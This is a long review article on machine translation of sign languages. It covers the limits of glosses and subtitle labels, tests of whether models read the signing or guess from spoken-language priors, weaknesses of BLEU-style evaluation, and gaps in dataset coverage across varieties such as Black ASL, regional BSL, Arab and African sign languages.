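In a preliminary count by Cormier and colleagues, conventional signs, the kind a dictionary can list, made up 62.0 per cent of BSL conversation. Pointing signs made up 22.9 per cent, gestures (including acting out what someone did) 8.7 per cent, fingerspelling 2.5 per cent and depicting signs 2.3 per cent. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite a similar estimate for conventional signs, under 60 per cent.

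Some of the remaining 40 per cent or so can still be glossed. Cormier and colleagues had labels for pointing signs, such as PT:PRO3 for "he", "she" or "it". But that label does not record where the signer pointed, and the location identifies the person. A gloss line can therefore contain an entry for every sign and still not show who did what.

The loss also depends on the type of signing. Cormier and colleagues compared their results with earlier counts for ASL and Australian Sign Language (Auslan). Depicting signs made up 0.9 per cent of formal ASL interviews, 1.1 per cent of casual conversation and 17.7 per cent of stories. The Auslan figures were 1.6, 7.3 and 21.4 per cent. The comparison between languages is rough because the ASL count covered only 4,111 signs and the projects distinguished signs from gestures differently. But in both languages, a system limited to dictionary signs would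 miss far more of a story than of an interview.

### The gloss pipeline as a bottleneck

Many early translation systems worked in two steps. A recognition model turned the video into a string of glosses, and a second model translated the glosses into a spoken language. This was convenient because good text-to-text translation software already existed for the second step.

The translation model never receives the video. If a question and a statement have the same gloss line, it gets the same input for both and cannot distinguish them. More training cannot solve this, because the raised eyebrows that marked the question are no longer in the data. Müller and colleagues call the result an "inherent and irrecoverable information loss". *Sigma* (2025) also explains that any sign the recognition step gets wrong goes into the translation step as if it were right.

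Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translation to or from glosses and judged that eight did not adequately discuss the limits of glosses. They acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective and that they probably missed some papers. All 14 papers used the Phoenix14T dataset, and 12 covered only German Sign Language (DGS) and German. The reviewers call better gloss translation scores on Phoenix14T "near meaningless" scientifically because the dataset is small, covers a single subject and contains interpreted signing.

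They also found that some papers scored gloss output with tools designed for ordinary text. BLEU, the usual score, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference. In one example from the DGS Corpus, standard settings split symbols off the glosses and counted them as matching words. The output scored 25.61 with those settings and 10.18 without them, a difference that could easily be mistaken for progress.

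Newer gloss-based systems often pass more than written glosses to the translation stage. Guo and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers train one part to recognise glosses and another to translate them, then join the two and continue training on whole sentences. The translation part then receives features of the video instead of written glosses, so information about the eyebrows can in principle get through. In early training, however, the recognition part still learns only the distinctions that glosses make. Müller and colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly to systems that pass on only the gloss string.

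### Subtitles as labels

Glossing is slow. *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators have labelled only about 15 per cent of the BSL Corpus video. How2Sign and YouTube-ASL have no glosses at all. Researchers have responded with gloss-free models, which learn to translate signing into text directly. In the audit, 18 of the 101 papers trained models directly on spoken-language translations. *SignRAG* (2026) describes a growing focus on this approach since then, and Google DeepMind's SL2T also works without glosses.

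A gloss-free model can use anything visible in the video, including the face and the signing space, but it still needs a training target, usually subtitles or another written translation. On interpreted television, the subtitler and the interpreter both work from the speech. Brown and colleagues point out that subtitlers routinely cut and simplify to fit the screen and viewers' reading speed. The interpreter leaves out other things, so the model learns from signing and subtitles that may differ in content and order. Desai and colleagues add that automatic captions make errors with technical terms and accents.

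Even an accurate subtitle records only what the spoken language expresses. If a signer shows which side a car passed on but the English subtitle doesn't mention it, a model can match the subtitle perfectly without using the position of the signer's hands. Over thousands of hours, training favours the distinctions that English makes and does little to teach the model others. Desai and colleagues give the example of a music video in sign language, where the lyrics are an accurate text for the song but don't capture the signer's artistic expression.

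Spoken-language word order enters the labels more directly when researchers turn subtitles into substitute glosses, known as pseudo-glosses. An earlier system, Sign2GPT, kept only certain kinds of word from the subtitles, such as nouns, adjectives and numerals. Guo and colleagues instead gave a large language model about 30 example sentences with their glosses and asked it to write glosses for the rest. They found that these pseudo-glosses "tend to follow the word order of the spoken language". To correct this, they trained a classifier to estimate when each pseudo-gloss appears in the video, then reordered the labels to match.

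The system that uses these pseudo-glosses outperformed earlier gloss-free systems on two benchmarks. Rearranging the labels corrects their order but not their content, because the method discards any label that the language model did not derive from the text. If the signer showed something that the subtitle left out, the pseudo-glosses leave it out too.

### What is lost without glosses

Glosses can help translation despite their faults. Guo and colleagues compiled the best BLEU scores as of April 2025, excluding systems with very large-scale pretraining. On Phoenix14T, the best gloss-based system scored 29.0 and the best gloss-free one 24.3. On CSL-Daily, a collection of everyday sentences in CSL, the scores were 25.8 and 20.6. In October 2025, *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) still credited a gloss-based model with the best results on both datasets.

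Some of this advantage may come simply from having extra guidance during training. *Sign Language Translation with Sentence Embedding Supervision* (2025) replaced the glosses in a simple system with numerical summaries of each German sentence's meaning, which software produces without annotators. The new system matched the gloss version's translation quality on Phoenix14T. It reached a BLEU score of 20 after 5,000 training steps, while the gloss version took 12,000 to finish. Because Phoenix14T's glosses are so simple, the experiment is weak evidence about what more detailed ones could contribute.

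Glosses also let a signer check a system's work by comparing the signs it recognised with the video to find where it went wrong. A gloss-free system produces only a sentence in the spoken language, which may be fluent even if it does not match the signing. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) describes glosses as anchors that tie the output to the video. It describes fluent text with no basis in the signing as the main failure of gloss-free models built on strong language models.

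Desai and colleagues do not regard glosses as inherently bad, but they call them "partial and subjective" and want researchers to explain which system they use and what it leaves out. Müller and colleagues ask whether translation through glosses is worth pursuing at all, though they say their advice holds only until software can gloss video automatically.

Brown and colleagues call the use of glosses "both useful and limiting". In SignGPT, a five-year British project on translation between BSL and English, they are trying to build software that proposes glosses for people to review. They also plan to add time-aligned labels for facial movements, pointing and depicting signs.

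## Do translation models read the signing or guess from the spoken language?

A model that translates signing into English uses both the video and its language prior, which is what it can predict from patterns in English alone. After "thank you very", the next word is almost certainly "much", so a model can produce it without using the video.

Translation models need a language prior because sign languages often have no separate sign for words such as "the" or "to", and the model has to supply them. The prior becomes a problem when it also supplies the content or outweighs something the signer clearly did. The output is then closer to what an English speaker would probably have said than to what the signer said, and it reads well, so someone who doesn't sign has no reason to doubt it.

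### Taking away the video

One way to detect guessing is to remove the video and see how much changes. *Grounding or Guessing?* describes such a test of a gloss-free system, SpaMo, and a gloss-based one, TwoStream-SLT. The researchers used Phoenix14T, the German weather forecasts, and CSL-Daily, the everyday sentences in CSL. For each word or piece of a word that a system wrote, they computed its probability with the correct video, with no video and with the video of a different sentence. They then calculated a margin:

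margin = log p(word, with the correct video) − log p(word, with no video or the wrong one, whichever is higher)

A margin near zero means that the system would probably have written the word without the video. The gloss-free system had lower margins on both datasets, and its internal state changed less when the video was removed. Translations that depended less on the video contained more invented content.

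The researchers then forced each system to start a translation with the German words for "from the". In one example, the gloss-free system continued with a fluent forecast, unrelated to the signing, of rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon. The gloss-based system did not keep the forced opening and described a strong low over the North Sea bringing snow, which was closer to the correct translation.

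The margins probably exaggerate the difference between the systems, because the gloss-free system writes pieces of words while the gloss-based one writes mostly whole words. Once a system has written the first half of a long German word, it can predict the second half without any video. The forced openings don't have this problem, but they come from only one system of each kind.

### One video, two sentences

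In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ASL grammar affect a model's output. Their benchmark, ASL-MTP, has 1,275 ASL videos, each with two English sentences. One translates the video correctly, and the other is equally good English but differs in one feature, such as a number or a negation. The videos show four signers and come from a linguistically annotated collection that few developers have used for training.

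In one video, the signer asks "Are Jen and Joe married?" The mismatched sentence is "Jen and Joe are married." In ASL, raised eyebrows can be the only difference between the two. The researchers did not ask the model for a translation. They measured how unlikely the model found each sentence, given the video, with a quantity called surprisal:

S = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁ | F) + log p(x₂ | x₁, F) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, F)]

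F is the information from the video, and x₁ to xₙ are the units of the sentence, which are roughly characters for the tested model. Each term uses the probability of a character, given the video and the characters before it. Dividing by n keeps long sentences from scoring worse because of their length.

The result for a pair is the surprisal of the mismatched sentence minus that of the matched one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's surprisal is 0.5 for the question about Jen and Joe and 0.3 for the statement. The signer asked the question, so the result is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A negative result means the model assigned a higher likelihood to the mismatched sentence, so it fails the pair. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive result, and choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

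The team tested SHuBERT+ByT5, a gloss-free model. SHuBERT learned from about 1,000 hours of ASL on YouTube and processes the mouth and eyes, each hand and the body separately. ByT5 is a language model that writes the English. The team also covered parts of the signer in grey to see which ones the model used. These are the percentages of pairs it got right:

| What the pairs test | Full video | Face hidden | Hands hidden | Both hidden |
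|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 77 | 61 | 55 |
| Fingerspelling | 78 | 72 | 49 | 43 |
| Depicting signs | 63 | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| Questions with "who", "when" and so on | 75 | 76 | 66 | 67 |
| Negative sentences | 80 | 77 | 69 | 68 |
| Positive sentences | 65 | 66 | 34 | 28 |
| "If" sentences, marked by hands and face | 70 | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| "If" sentences, marked without the hands | 68 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
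| Statements | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Yes/no questions, marked by hands and face | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes/no questions, marked without the hands | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |

The result for numbers is good evidence that the model uses the signing. "The movie starts at 7" and "The movie starts at 8" are equally plausible in English, yet the model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to chance when the team hid the hands and face. Of the results above chance, the one for depicting signs was the weakest. In one pair of sentences from that test, the handshape shows a group of friends, and the model has to prefer "Are the friends going out?" to "Is the friend going out?"

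The model's 97 per cent accuracy on statements is not evidence that it understood the signing. It preferred the English statement for almost every video. It chose the question for 3 per cent of signed statements and about 7 per cent of signed questions, so the signing hardly affected its choice. Karabüklü and colleagues call this a declarative bias but do not trace its cause. A language prior is a likely explanation, since statements are far more common than yes/no questions in most English text.

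The simple gloss line for the car example didn't show that the sentence was a question. SHuBERT+ByT5 doesn't use glosses and receives images of the eyes, but it would probably also turn "Did a car drive slowly past a person?" into a statement. Removing glosses gives a model access to the information they leave out, but doesn't ensure that the model learns to use it.

### What the other scores hide

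The negation results show the same problem in a milder form. With the hands hidden, the model chose the negative English sentence for 69 per cent of the negative videos and 66 per cent of the positive ones, so the face and body position barely helped it tell "Bob has sent the letter" from "Bob hasn't sent the letter". With the full video, the figures were 80 and 35 per cent, so nearly all of its ability to detect negation came from the hands.

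The model got 67 per cent of the "who" and "when" questions right with the hands and face hidden, compared with 75 per cent for the full video. Much of the full-video score must come from the body's movements or from one question being more usual English than the other, so chance is a poor baseline for some rows of the table.

The "if" sentences are also a weak test because the team made every mismatched sentence by changing "if" to "when", and "when" is never the correct word. A model that always preferred "if" would score 100 per cent. The 68 per cent score on sentences that mark "if" without the hands is therefore weak evidence that the model notices raised eyebrows, especially as the score stayed at 68 when the eyes and eyebrows were hidden. There are also only 50 of these sentences.

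A model might fail when a grey patch covers the face only because its training data contained no such patches. To check this, the team trained new versions of SHuBERT, one without the face and one with only the hands, and combined each with ByT5 as before. Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed between 4 and 11 per cent, and most of the other results changed in much the same way as in the original test.

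Two results did not fit. The version without the face got 54 per cent of the "who" and "when" questions right, compared with 75 per cent for the original, which suggests that the original had learned something from the face. But the hands-only version, also without the face, got 63 per cent. The version without the face also rose from 70 to 89 per cent on "if" sentences marked by hands and face. Removing the eyebrows can't have helped it read those sentences, so it may have developed a stronger bias towards "if".

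### Why BLEURT missed the fault

Karabüklü and colleagues also had the model translate the same videos. The average BLEURT score varied little across the rows of the table, from 0.41 to 0.54. The yes/no questions marked without the hands had the second-highest average, 0.52, although the model had preferred the correct sentence in only 9 per cent of those pairs.

A single score can't isolate a grammatical feature. In one example, the correct translation was "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?" and the model produced "Why do you think this is ASL?" It got the question word right and almost everything else wrong, so its BLEURT score was low. A translation that has the right people and events but turns a question into a statement may still get a high BLEURT score, because most of the meaning matches. Across the rows, the correlation between BLEURT and the paired-sentence results ranged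 from −0.17 to 0.36.

The paired test measures which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability, not how often it turns a question into a statement when translating freely. The two should be related, but the error rate in free translation would matter more to a user.

### What BLEU rewards

BLEU-4, the standard version of BLEU in this field, counts matching runs of up to four words. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) examined how six translation systems achieve their BLEU-4 scores on Phoenix14T and CSL-Daily. Five systems were gloss-free, and the sixth had also learned from glosses. The researchers hid the signers' hands, faces or both, shuffled the video frames, and replaced the visual information with random noise.

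When both hands were hidden in the Phoenix14T videos, three of the gloss-free systems kept 80 to 83 per cent of their BLEU-4 score. When the face was hidden instead, each of the six systems tested kept 53 to 68 per cent. With the hands and face both hidden, the gloss-free systems scored 7.3 points on average. On the intact videos, the best of the six systems scored only 2.5 points higher than the worst, so Ranum and colleagues argue that a higher BLEU-4 score is not enough to show that a system understands signing better.

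They describe the 7.3 points as what a system scores while "reading none of the signing", which overstates the result. The arms and body were still visible, and the masks followed the outline of each hand, so they may have revealed some handshapes. Rectangular masks lowered the scores further but did not change the pattern. With random noise, which removes the signing completely, no system scored more than 1.2 points. So the systems need the video, but they can get much of their score from a small part of the signing.

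Ranum and colleagues then found that, on average, 37 per cent of the BLEU-4 score came from function words, such as prepositions, articles and auxiliary verbs. German prepositions appear 1,155 times in the Phoenix14T test sentences but only 57 times in the glosses.

That comparison understates how much of this content is in the signing, because glosses leave out most uses of space. The noise test is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on glosses. When the video was pure noise, the systems still produced 69 per cent as many correct function words as normal on Phoenix14T and 78 per cent as many on CSL-Daily, but only 7 to 16 per cent as many correct content words. A developer can therefore raise a system's BLEU-4 score by improving its German, without improving how accurately it interprets German Sign Language.

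Repetition in the data also raises scores. Thirty-one of the Phoenix14T test sentences appear word for word in the training data. Their translations averaged 52.5 on BLEU-4, compared with 21.4 for the rest.

### Scoring by questions

Ranum and colleagues propose measuring how much content a translation preserves. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about the reference sentence. For "Then a few cloud fields come", one question is how many cloud fields come, with the options "many", "several", "a few", "one", "no" and "not stated". The software discards questions that it can answer without the sentence, questions that it can't answer with the sentence, and questions with more than one correct answer. The model then answers the remaining questions using only the system's translation, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

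In the team's tests on pairs of ordinary sentences in six languages, the method's scores followed human ratings of similarity about twice as closely as BLEU-4 did. One person judged 200 of the questions and found 96 per cent usable. In a similar check of 50 answers based on real system translations, the person and the software agreed on 46. In the other four, the software chose an answer where the person thought the translation didn't contain one, so the method slightly overrates translations.

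On Phoenix14T, the five gloss-free systems scored between 52.6 and 56.2 per cent, too close together to rank. The system trained on glosses scored 65.5 per cent, 9.3 points above the best of them. On BLEU-4 it had ranked second, with 23.5 points against 23.6 for a gloss-free system. On CSL-Daily its lead was 20.4 points, but there the BLEU-4 gap was also large, 28.2 to 16.9.

These results agree with *Grounding or Guessing?* and strengthen the case for glosses, even though glosses record so little of the signing. But the two studies are not independent confirmations, because the gloss-based system in *Beyond BLEU* is a simpler version of TwoStream-SLT, the one in *Grounding or Guessing?*. Its advantage may come from its design as well as its labels.

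How much a system can guess also depends on the subject matter. With the hands hidden, the six systems kept 64 to 80 per cent of their question scores on Phoenix14T but only 4 to 16 per cent on CSL-Daily. Phoenix14T consists of weather forecasts, which repeat the same few topics and phrases, while CSL-Daily covers a wider range of everyday life.

Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of BLEU in *SLU-2K*. They wrote 2,350 multiple-choice questions for the same two datasets and had 20 people check more than a fifth of them. On Phoenix14T, the gloss-free systems MMSTL and SpaMo had similar BLEU-4 scores, 25.7 and 24.3, but their translations supported the right answer to 75.2 and 68.5 per cent of the questions. On CSL-Daily, MMSTL's figure fell to 56.7 per cent overall and 25.3 per cent on questions about numbers.

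The last figure does not necessarily contradict the 87 per cent for numbers in ASL-MTP, because choosing between "7" and "8" is much easier than writing the right number in a translation, and the studies tested different models in different languages. The 6.7-point gap on Phoenix14T conflicts more directly with *Beyond BLEU*, which found no reliable difference between gloss-free systems, but both findings may be right because the two studies tested different systems.

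Both question-based methods take their questions from the written reference rather than the signing, a weakness that matters for bias. The Phoenix14T references are what the German presenter said. If the interpreter left out "temporarily", a system can only guess the answer to a question about it, and a correct guess raises its score. The questions also can't test anything that the signer showed but the presenter didn't say.

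### The mouth and the eyebrows

Hiding the face hurt all six systems in *Beyond BLEU* but made little difference to most of the ASL-MTP results. This may be because some parts of the face matter more than others. In ASL-MTP, hiding the mouth lowered accuracy on numbers from 87 to 78 per cent and on fingerspelling from 78 to 70, while hiding the eyes and eyebrows lowered these scores only to 82 and 75. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that mouthing may have helped the model identify signs.

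Pham and Avramidis (2025), in *The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition*, separated the parts of the face more directly. They took video clips of 12 signs from the DGS Corpus and trained two recognition models on different regions of the picture. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Part of the picture | CSN model | MViT model |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 20.6 | 22.4 |
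| Mouth | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| Whole face | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Upper body and hands | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Upper body and hands, plus eyes | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Upper body and hands, plus mouth | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| Upper body and hands, plus whole face | 87.3 | 87.0 |

The models identified about half the clips correctly from the mouth alone, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing among 12 signs. Adding the mouth to the hands helped about as much as adding the whole face, though the reported improvement was statistically significant only for CSN. Half of the 12 signs use an extended index finger, and Pham and Avramidis think the mouthed German words helped the models tell them apart.

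The eyes added almost nothing in this study, but it tested only how signers identify single signs. Eyebrows can mark a question in a full sentence, so the result doesn't mean that the eyes matter little in signing. ASL-MTP tests grammar as well as word identification.

Together, the two studies suggest that models learn to use the mouth, the part of the face most closely tied to spoken language. Training directly rewards a model for using mouthed words that also appear in the subtitle, while eyebrows that turn a statement into a question may change only the text's word order and punctuation. The Phoenix14T systems may therefore be lip-reading German to some extent. Nobody has confirmed this, because *Beyond BLEU* hid the whole face rather than the mouth alone.

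A signer's face can also identify a word when the hands are ambiguous. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of TOURIST and TRAVEL in Azerbaijani Sign Language. A model given only hand positions confused the two signs in 37 per cent of tests, and adding the face reduced this to 11 per cent. This example doesn't show how common such pairs are.

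### What reaches the model

Some models can't use the eyebrows because their input doesn't include them. Of the 101 papers that Desai and colleagues audited, 34 used pose landmarks. The software that extracts these landmarks was trained on videos of actions or gestures, not on signing, which uses much finer differences in handshape. Some researchers then remove landmarks to simplify the data. The audit cites one proposal for a reduced set with no facial expression, even for continuous signing. A model given this set receives the same data for "Jen and Joe are married" and "Are Jen and Joe married?" if only the eyebrows differ.

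In *Evaluating the Immediate Applicability of Pose Estimation for Sign Language Recognition*, Moryossef, Tsochantaridis and colleagues (2021) asked how much information landmarks lose. In *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation*, O'Brien, Sant and colleagues (2026) compared eight landmark programs, none of them specialised for sign language, by training the same translation model on the output of each. When a program failed to find a hand, the team's software filled the gap with zeros, so the translation model received no information about that hand. Programs that often missed hands tended to lead to worse translations.

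Signers often move one hand in front of the other or in front of the face. In 15 such cases, a program called Sapiens located the hidden parts correctly every time, while OpenPifPaf did so once. Such errors are likely in depicting signs that use both hands, as in the car example.

The effect on translation is less certain. The two best programs led to a BLEU score of about 11.5, compared with about 10 for MediaPipe, which many researchers use by default. That gap is small and was measured on Phoenix14T, where BLEU is a poor measure of understanding. O'Brien and colleagues also note that researchers use landmarks because they need less computing power than video and partly hide the signer's identity.

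Models that work from video can inherit a different bias from their pretraining data. Desai and colleagues found that 42 of the 59 papers using video or images relied on pretraining. In 24 of those, the pretraining data contained no signing and was most often ImageNet, which consists of photographs, or Kinetics, which consists of clips of people doing things. A model can learn to recognise swimming from the pool and the splashing, without attending to finger shapes. The audit cites a finding that pretraining on Kinetics alone gave models no ability to recognise signs.

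Later training on signing can make up for much of this. Pham and Avramidis's two models were both pretrained on Kinetics and still identified more than 80 per cent of their clips, although the task covered only 12 signs, with hundreds of examples of each. It is not known whether such models do worse on particular kinds of signs. None of the 101 papers measured the biases from pretraining.

*FEA-SLT* (2026) describes a gloss-free translation system that processes facial expressions separately and then combines them with information from the hands, because models with a single input stream may underuse the face. But SHuBERT also processes the face separately, and SHuBERT+ByT5 still failed on yes/no questions. Separate processing may not be enough if the model rarely needs the face to produce the training text.

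### The models nobody has tested this way

The most detailed evidence on grammar comes from one model, because few developers give the access needed for ASL-MTP's test. SHuBERT+ByT5 was the only model Karabüklü and colleagues found that others are free to retrain and that lets researchers see the probability of each character and hide parts of the signer. The evidence on BLEU comes from two benchmarks that together have fewer than 30,000 videos and only 19 signers.

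Testa and colleagues had two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and a small version of Qwen3-VL, translate the Phoenix14T videos. Neither had special training in signing. Software that used their translations to answer five-option questions got 7.4 and 5.5 per cent right, respectively. Random guessing would get 20 per cent, but the team had kept only questions that the software got wrong without the sentence, which probably explains the lower scores.

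*Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* reports a clear case of text overriding video. The researchers gave a larger version of Qwen3-VL an alphabetical list of 300 glosses and asked it to identify the ASL sign in each of 668 clips. It answered ABOUT, the first word on the list, 457 times. With the list reversed, its most common answers were YOUR and YOU, which were now at the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no comparable effect. *CNSL-bench* (2026), a test based on dictionary entries for China's national sign language, found that general-purpose models performed well below humans. These tests measure vocabulary, so they can't show whether a model that knows the signs also follows the grammar.

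Nobody appears to have published a paired-sentence or masking test of SL2T, Google DeepMind's translation model. It was trained on at least 100 times as many hours of signing as SHuBERT and may well handle questions better. Its high BLEURT score doesn't show whether it does, because BLEURT didn't reveal the fault in SHuBERT+ByT5. Google DeepMind could run ASL-MTP, since it has access to the model's probabilities. Outsiders without that access could film pairs of ASL sentences that differ only in the eyebrows and check whether the translations differ.

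## Which varieties of signing and which deaf cultures are left out?

Signs vary by region, age, ethnicity and schooling, but a dataset includes only the forms its creators filmed and kept. A model can therefore fail on a signer whose signs are missing from its training data, even if it makes full use of the video.

### Black ASL and regional BSL

Black ASL, the best-documented ethnic variety of ASL, grew out of segregated schools. From the late 1860s, southern states in the US ran separate schools or departments for Black deaf children, and Louisiana did not finish integrating its schools until 1978. The pupils signed mostly with one another. Many white schools banned signing in class in favour of speech, a policy that Black schools adopted later and less strictly.

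*The Hidden Treasure of Black ASL* (2011), by Carolyn McCaskill and colleagues, describes the main study of this variety. The team filmed 96 Black signers in six southern states, some of whom had attended segregated schools and others who had grown up after integration. Older Black signers used both hands more often than white signers for signs that one hand can make, and more often kept signs at the forehead that other people lower towards the cheek. Black signers also tended to use a larger signing space, repeat themselves more and mouth less. Some younger signers borrowed expressions from African American English.

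ASL dictionaries usually give the two-handed form and the forehead position, so on those points Black ASL is closer to the dictionary forms and can't be considered a careless version of ASL. The difference in mouthing may affect software, since a model that has learned to rely on mouthing has less information when the signer mouths little.

British Sign Language (BSL) varies mainly by region, because deaf children in different cities went to different schools. In *Lexical Variation and Change in British Sign Language* (2014), Rose Stamp and colleagues compared signs for colours, countries, numbers and British place names, using the BSL Corpus, whose signers came from eight cities. Signers' choices depended on their age, where they went to school and whether they came from a deaf or a hearing family. Younger people used fewer regional signs, and the change was faster among those from hearing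 families. Residents and outsiders use different signs for the names of some cities.

A dataset that recruits mostly young signers will make BSL look more uniform than it is, as will BOBSL, with its formal television signing. Even a model trained on more than a thousand hours of BSL may have difficulty recognising a local number sign used by an older signer.

### How collection rules filter variation

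*ASL Citizen* fixed each label before anyone recorded, to avoid the unreliable labels of scraped video. Its signs came from the ASL-LEX database. For each sign, a contributor watched a video of a trained ASL model, the "seed signer", and then recorded their own version. The English gloss stayed hidden unless the contributor chose to see it, to keep attention on the ASL.

The method produced 83,399 videos with clean labels, about 30 for each sign. But as Desai and colleagues point out, contributors copied the seed signer's sign instead of providing their own, so a contributor who used a different regional sign for the same thing had no way to record it. The videos still vary in speed, repetition and the way people carried out the movement, and the creators kept those differences on purpose.

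Sem-Lex, the other large collection of single ASL signs that the audit examined, let contributors offer their own signs, but its team discarded any that were not on a predetermined list. The team also aimed to recruit signers of different races and genders. Desai and colleagues see a conflict between this aim and the use of a list, because ASL dictionaries have historically favoured the signing of white people. The list may exclude signs that Black contributors use among themselves, so the dataset would include Black signers but little of their vocabulary.

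This criticism is based on the collection procedure. The audit does not report how many signs the Sem-Lex team discarded or who produced them, so the size of the loss is unknown. The rules also have a practical reason. If two of ASL Citizen's 52 signers used a regional sign, the dataset would hold only about two examples of it, too few for most models to learn from.

ASL Citizen is intended for dictionary lookup, in which a user films a sign and the software returns a ranked list of matches. In tests on people who were not in the training data, the right sign was among the first ten 91 per cent of the time. But those people had also copied the seed signer, so the figure covers only signs in the dataset's vocabulary. A user who films any other sign will get a list of wrong matches, and a learner could easily conclude that the person they saw had signed wrongly.

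Desai and colleagues argue more broadly that dataset creators choose which kinds of variation they want. ASL Citizen's creators valued variation in lighting, background and camera angle, and Sem-Lex's valued variation in race and gender, but both teams treated variation in vocabulary as label noise.

### Who counts as fluent

Both teams also aimed to film "fluent" deaf signers. It makes sense to want people who have signed since early childhood, because their grammar tends to be more consistent.

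Desai and colleagues object to presenting one group as deaf signers in general, as they say the Sem-Lex team did, but not to studying one group. Doctors often discourage hearing parents from using a sign language with their deaf children. A rule like Sem-Lex's, which admits only childhood learners, then excludes those who learned to sign later as a result. The audit adds that ideas of fluency tend to be based on white, able-bodied people who learned early. Signers with another disability may form signs differently, and so does a fluent signer holding a cup in one hand. Video datasets are also of little use to DeafBlind people who sign by touch.

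ASL Citizen's contributors were between 20 and 72 years old, came from 16 US states and had between 2 and 65 years of experience with ASL. Forty-nine identified as Deaf and three as hard of hearing. The team recruited them through email lists and its deaf researchers' social networks, which probably favours people with ties to universities and deaf organisations.

The purpose of the data settles part of this dispute. A recognition system has to understand whoever uses it, including people who learned to sign at 15. An avatar that signs to the public needs to be trained on people whose signing deaf viewers find clear and natural. The warning from Gallaudet's linguists about online ASL concerned people who learned late and do not use it daily. It doesn't cover a deaf adult who learned at 15 and has signed every day for 30 years, but Sem-Lex's definition would probably exclude that person.

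### Which languages have data

Dataset coverage varies more between sign languages than within them. *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) indexes 120 datasets covering only 35 of the world's sign languages. Five of these languages have five or more datasets each, 11 have two to four, and 19 have only one. Most of the data comes from Europe, North America and East Asia. The survey describes the sign languages of Africa, South Asia, and Indigenous and village communities as largely unrepresented.

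That is too sweeping for South Asia, since the survey's own tables list at least five datasets for Indian Sign Language and four for Bangla. The greater problem there is small size. One of the Indian datasets has 600 recordings of 22 signs, and a Pakistani one has 248 videos of 31 signs. Counting datasets gives these the same weight as the much larger YouTube-ASL.

The survey also warns that white, Western signers dominate the benchmarks. This may be true of some benchmarks, but several of the largest datasets are Chinese, and the records are too incomplete to check the claim. Ni and colleagues found full information about the signers for 10 of 54 datasets of single signs and 9 of 34 datasets of continuous signing. Only 10 of 108 datasets gave the signers' dominant hand, though about one person in ten is left-handed and left-handed signers usually mirror the signs.

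Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Sign Language Processing*, describe how researchers choose the well-known German and Chinese benchmarks so that their results can be compared, which makes those benchmarks better known still. Indian Sign Language is an example of how new data can change this. The iSign corpus, released in 2024, has 252 hours of video and more than 118,000 pairs of signed and English sentences. The workshop's organisers then set up three competitions on Indian Sign Language, which drew 60 team registrations. The best published translation score on iSign is a BLEU-4 of 8.58, far below the scores in the 20s that systems reach on German weather forecasts, though iSign is not limited to one subject.

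Earlier surveys of what deaf people want from the technology also centred on Western countries and users of ASL, according to *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey of deaf and hard of hearing people in several parts of the world.

### "Arabic Sign Language"

Ni and colleagues' tables give "Arabic" as the language of at least seven datasets, and list Algerian and Saudi datasets separately. The shared name is easier to defend for the two of the seven that contain only handshapes for letters, because Arab countries share a script. The other five contain signs, including 710 for use in schools, 215 for deaf drivers and 502 in KArSL, a general collection recorded by three signers.

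Deaf people across the Arab world use several sign languages, although hearing people there share written Arabic. Kinda Al-Fityani and Carol Padden compared basic vocabulary from Jordan, Kuwait, Libya and Palestine in *Sign Languages in the Arab World* (2010) and concluded that the sign languages had too little in common to be dialects of one language. Officials in the region have promoted a unified vocabulary, which some deaf people have objected to because it replaces the signs they use.

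The label "Arabic" therefore groups sign languages by the spoken language around them, as if someone filed ASL and BSL together as "English Sign Language". It also affects the survey's count. By Ni and colleagues' threshold, the five datasets of signs are enough to put "Arabic" among the languages with the most data, although they may not include the sign language that a deaf person in Libya uses. A developer who combined the seven datasets would also give a model several different signs under one label, the same fault as in WLASL, where two different signs are labelled PRESENT.

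No technical rule determines where one sign language ends and another begins, and deaf communities themselves disagree about it. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that counting every regional and urban variety as a separate language would give Indonesia alone more than 500 sign languages. Dataset creators can at least state the country and city where their signers live.

Newer datasets are more specific. *Interview with Sarah Alyami* (Scallan, 2026) describes Isharah, the first large collection of whole sentences in Saudi Sign Language. Alyami built it during her doctoral research to reflect everyday conditions instead of a studio, and she is now extending its range of language and settings. An earlier Saudi dataset, listed in Ni and colleagues' tables, had 40 signs.

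### African sign languages and the reach of ASL

AfriSign, which Shester Gueuwou and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to provide translation data for several African sign languages at once. It covers six, and its videos are Bible translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. The same year, Gueuwou's team released JWSign, which uses the same source and has 2,530 hours of video in 98 sign languages.

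For many of the sign languages in AfriSign, hardly any other video with matching text exists. Having the same passages in many languages also makes comparison easy. But one organisation chose the signers, the signing is a prepared translation of a written text, and Bible verses contain little of what someone would say at a clinic or a market. A good score on AfriSign would therefore be weak evidence that a system could handle conversation in either place.

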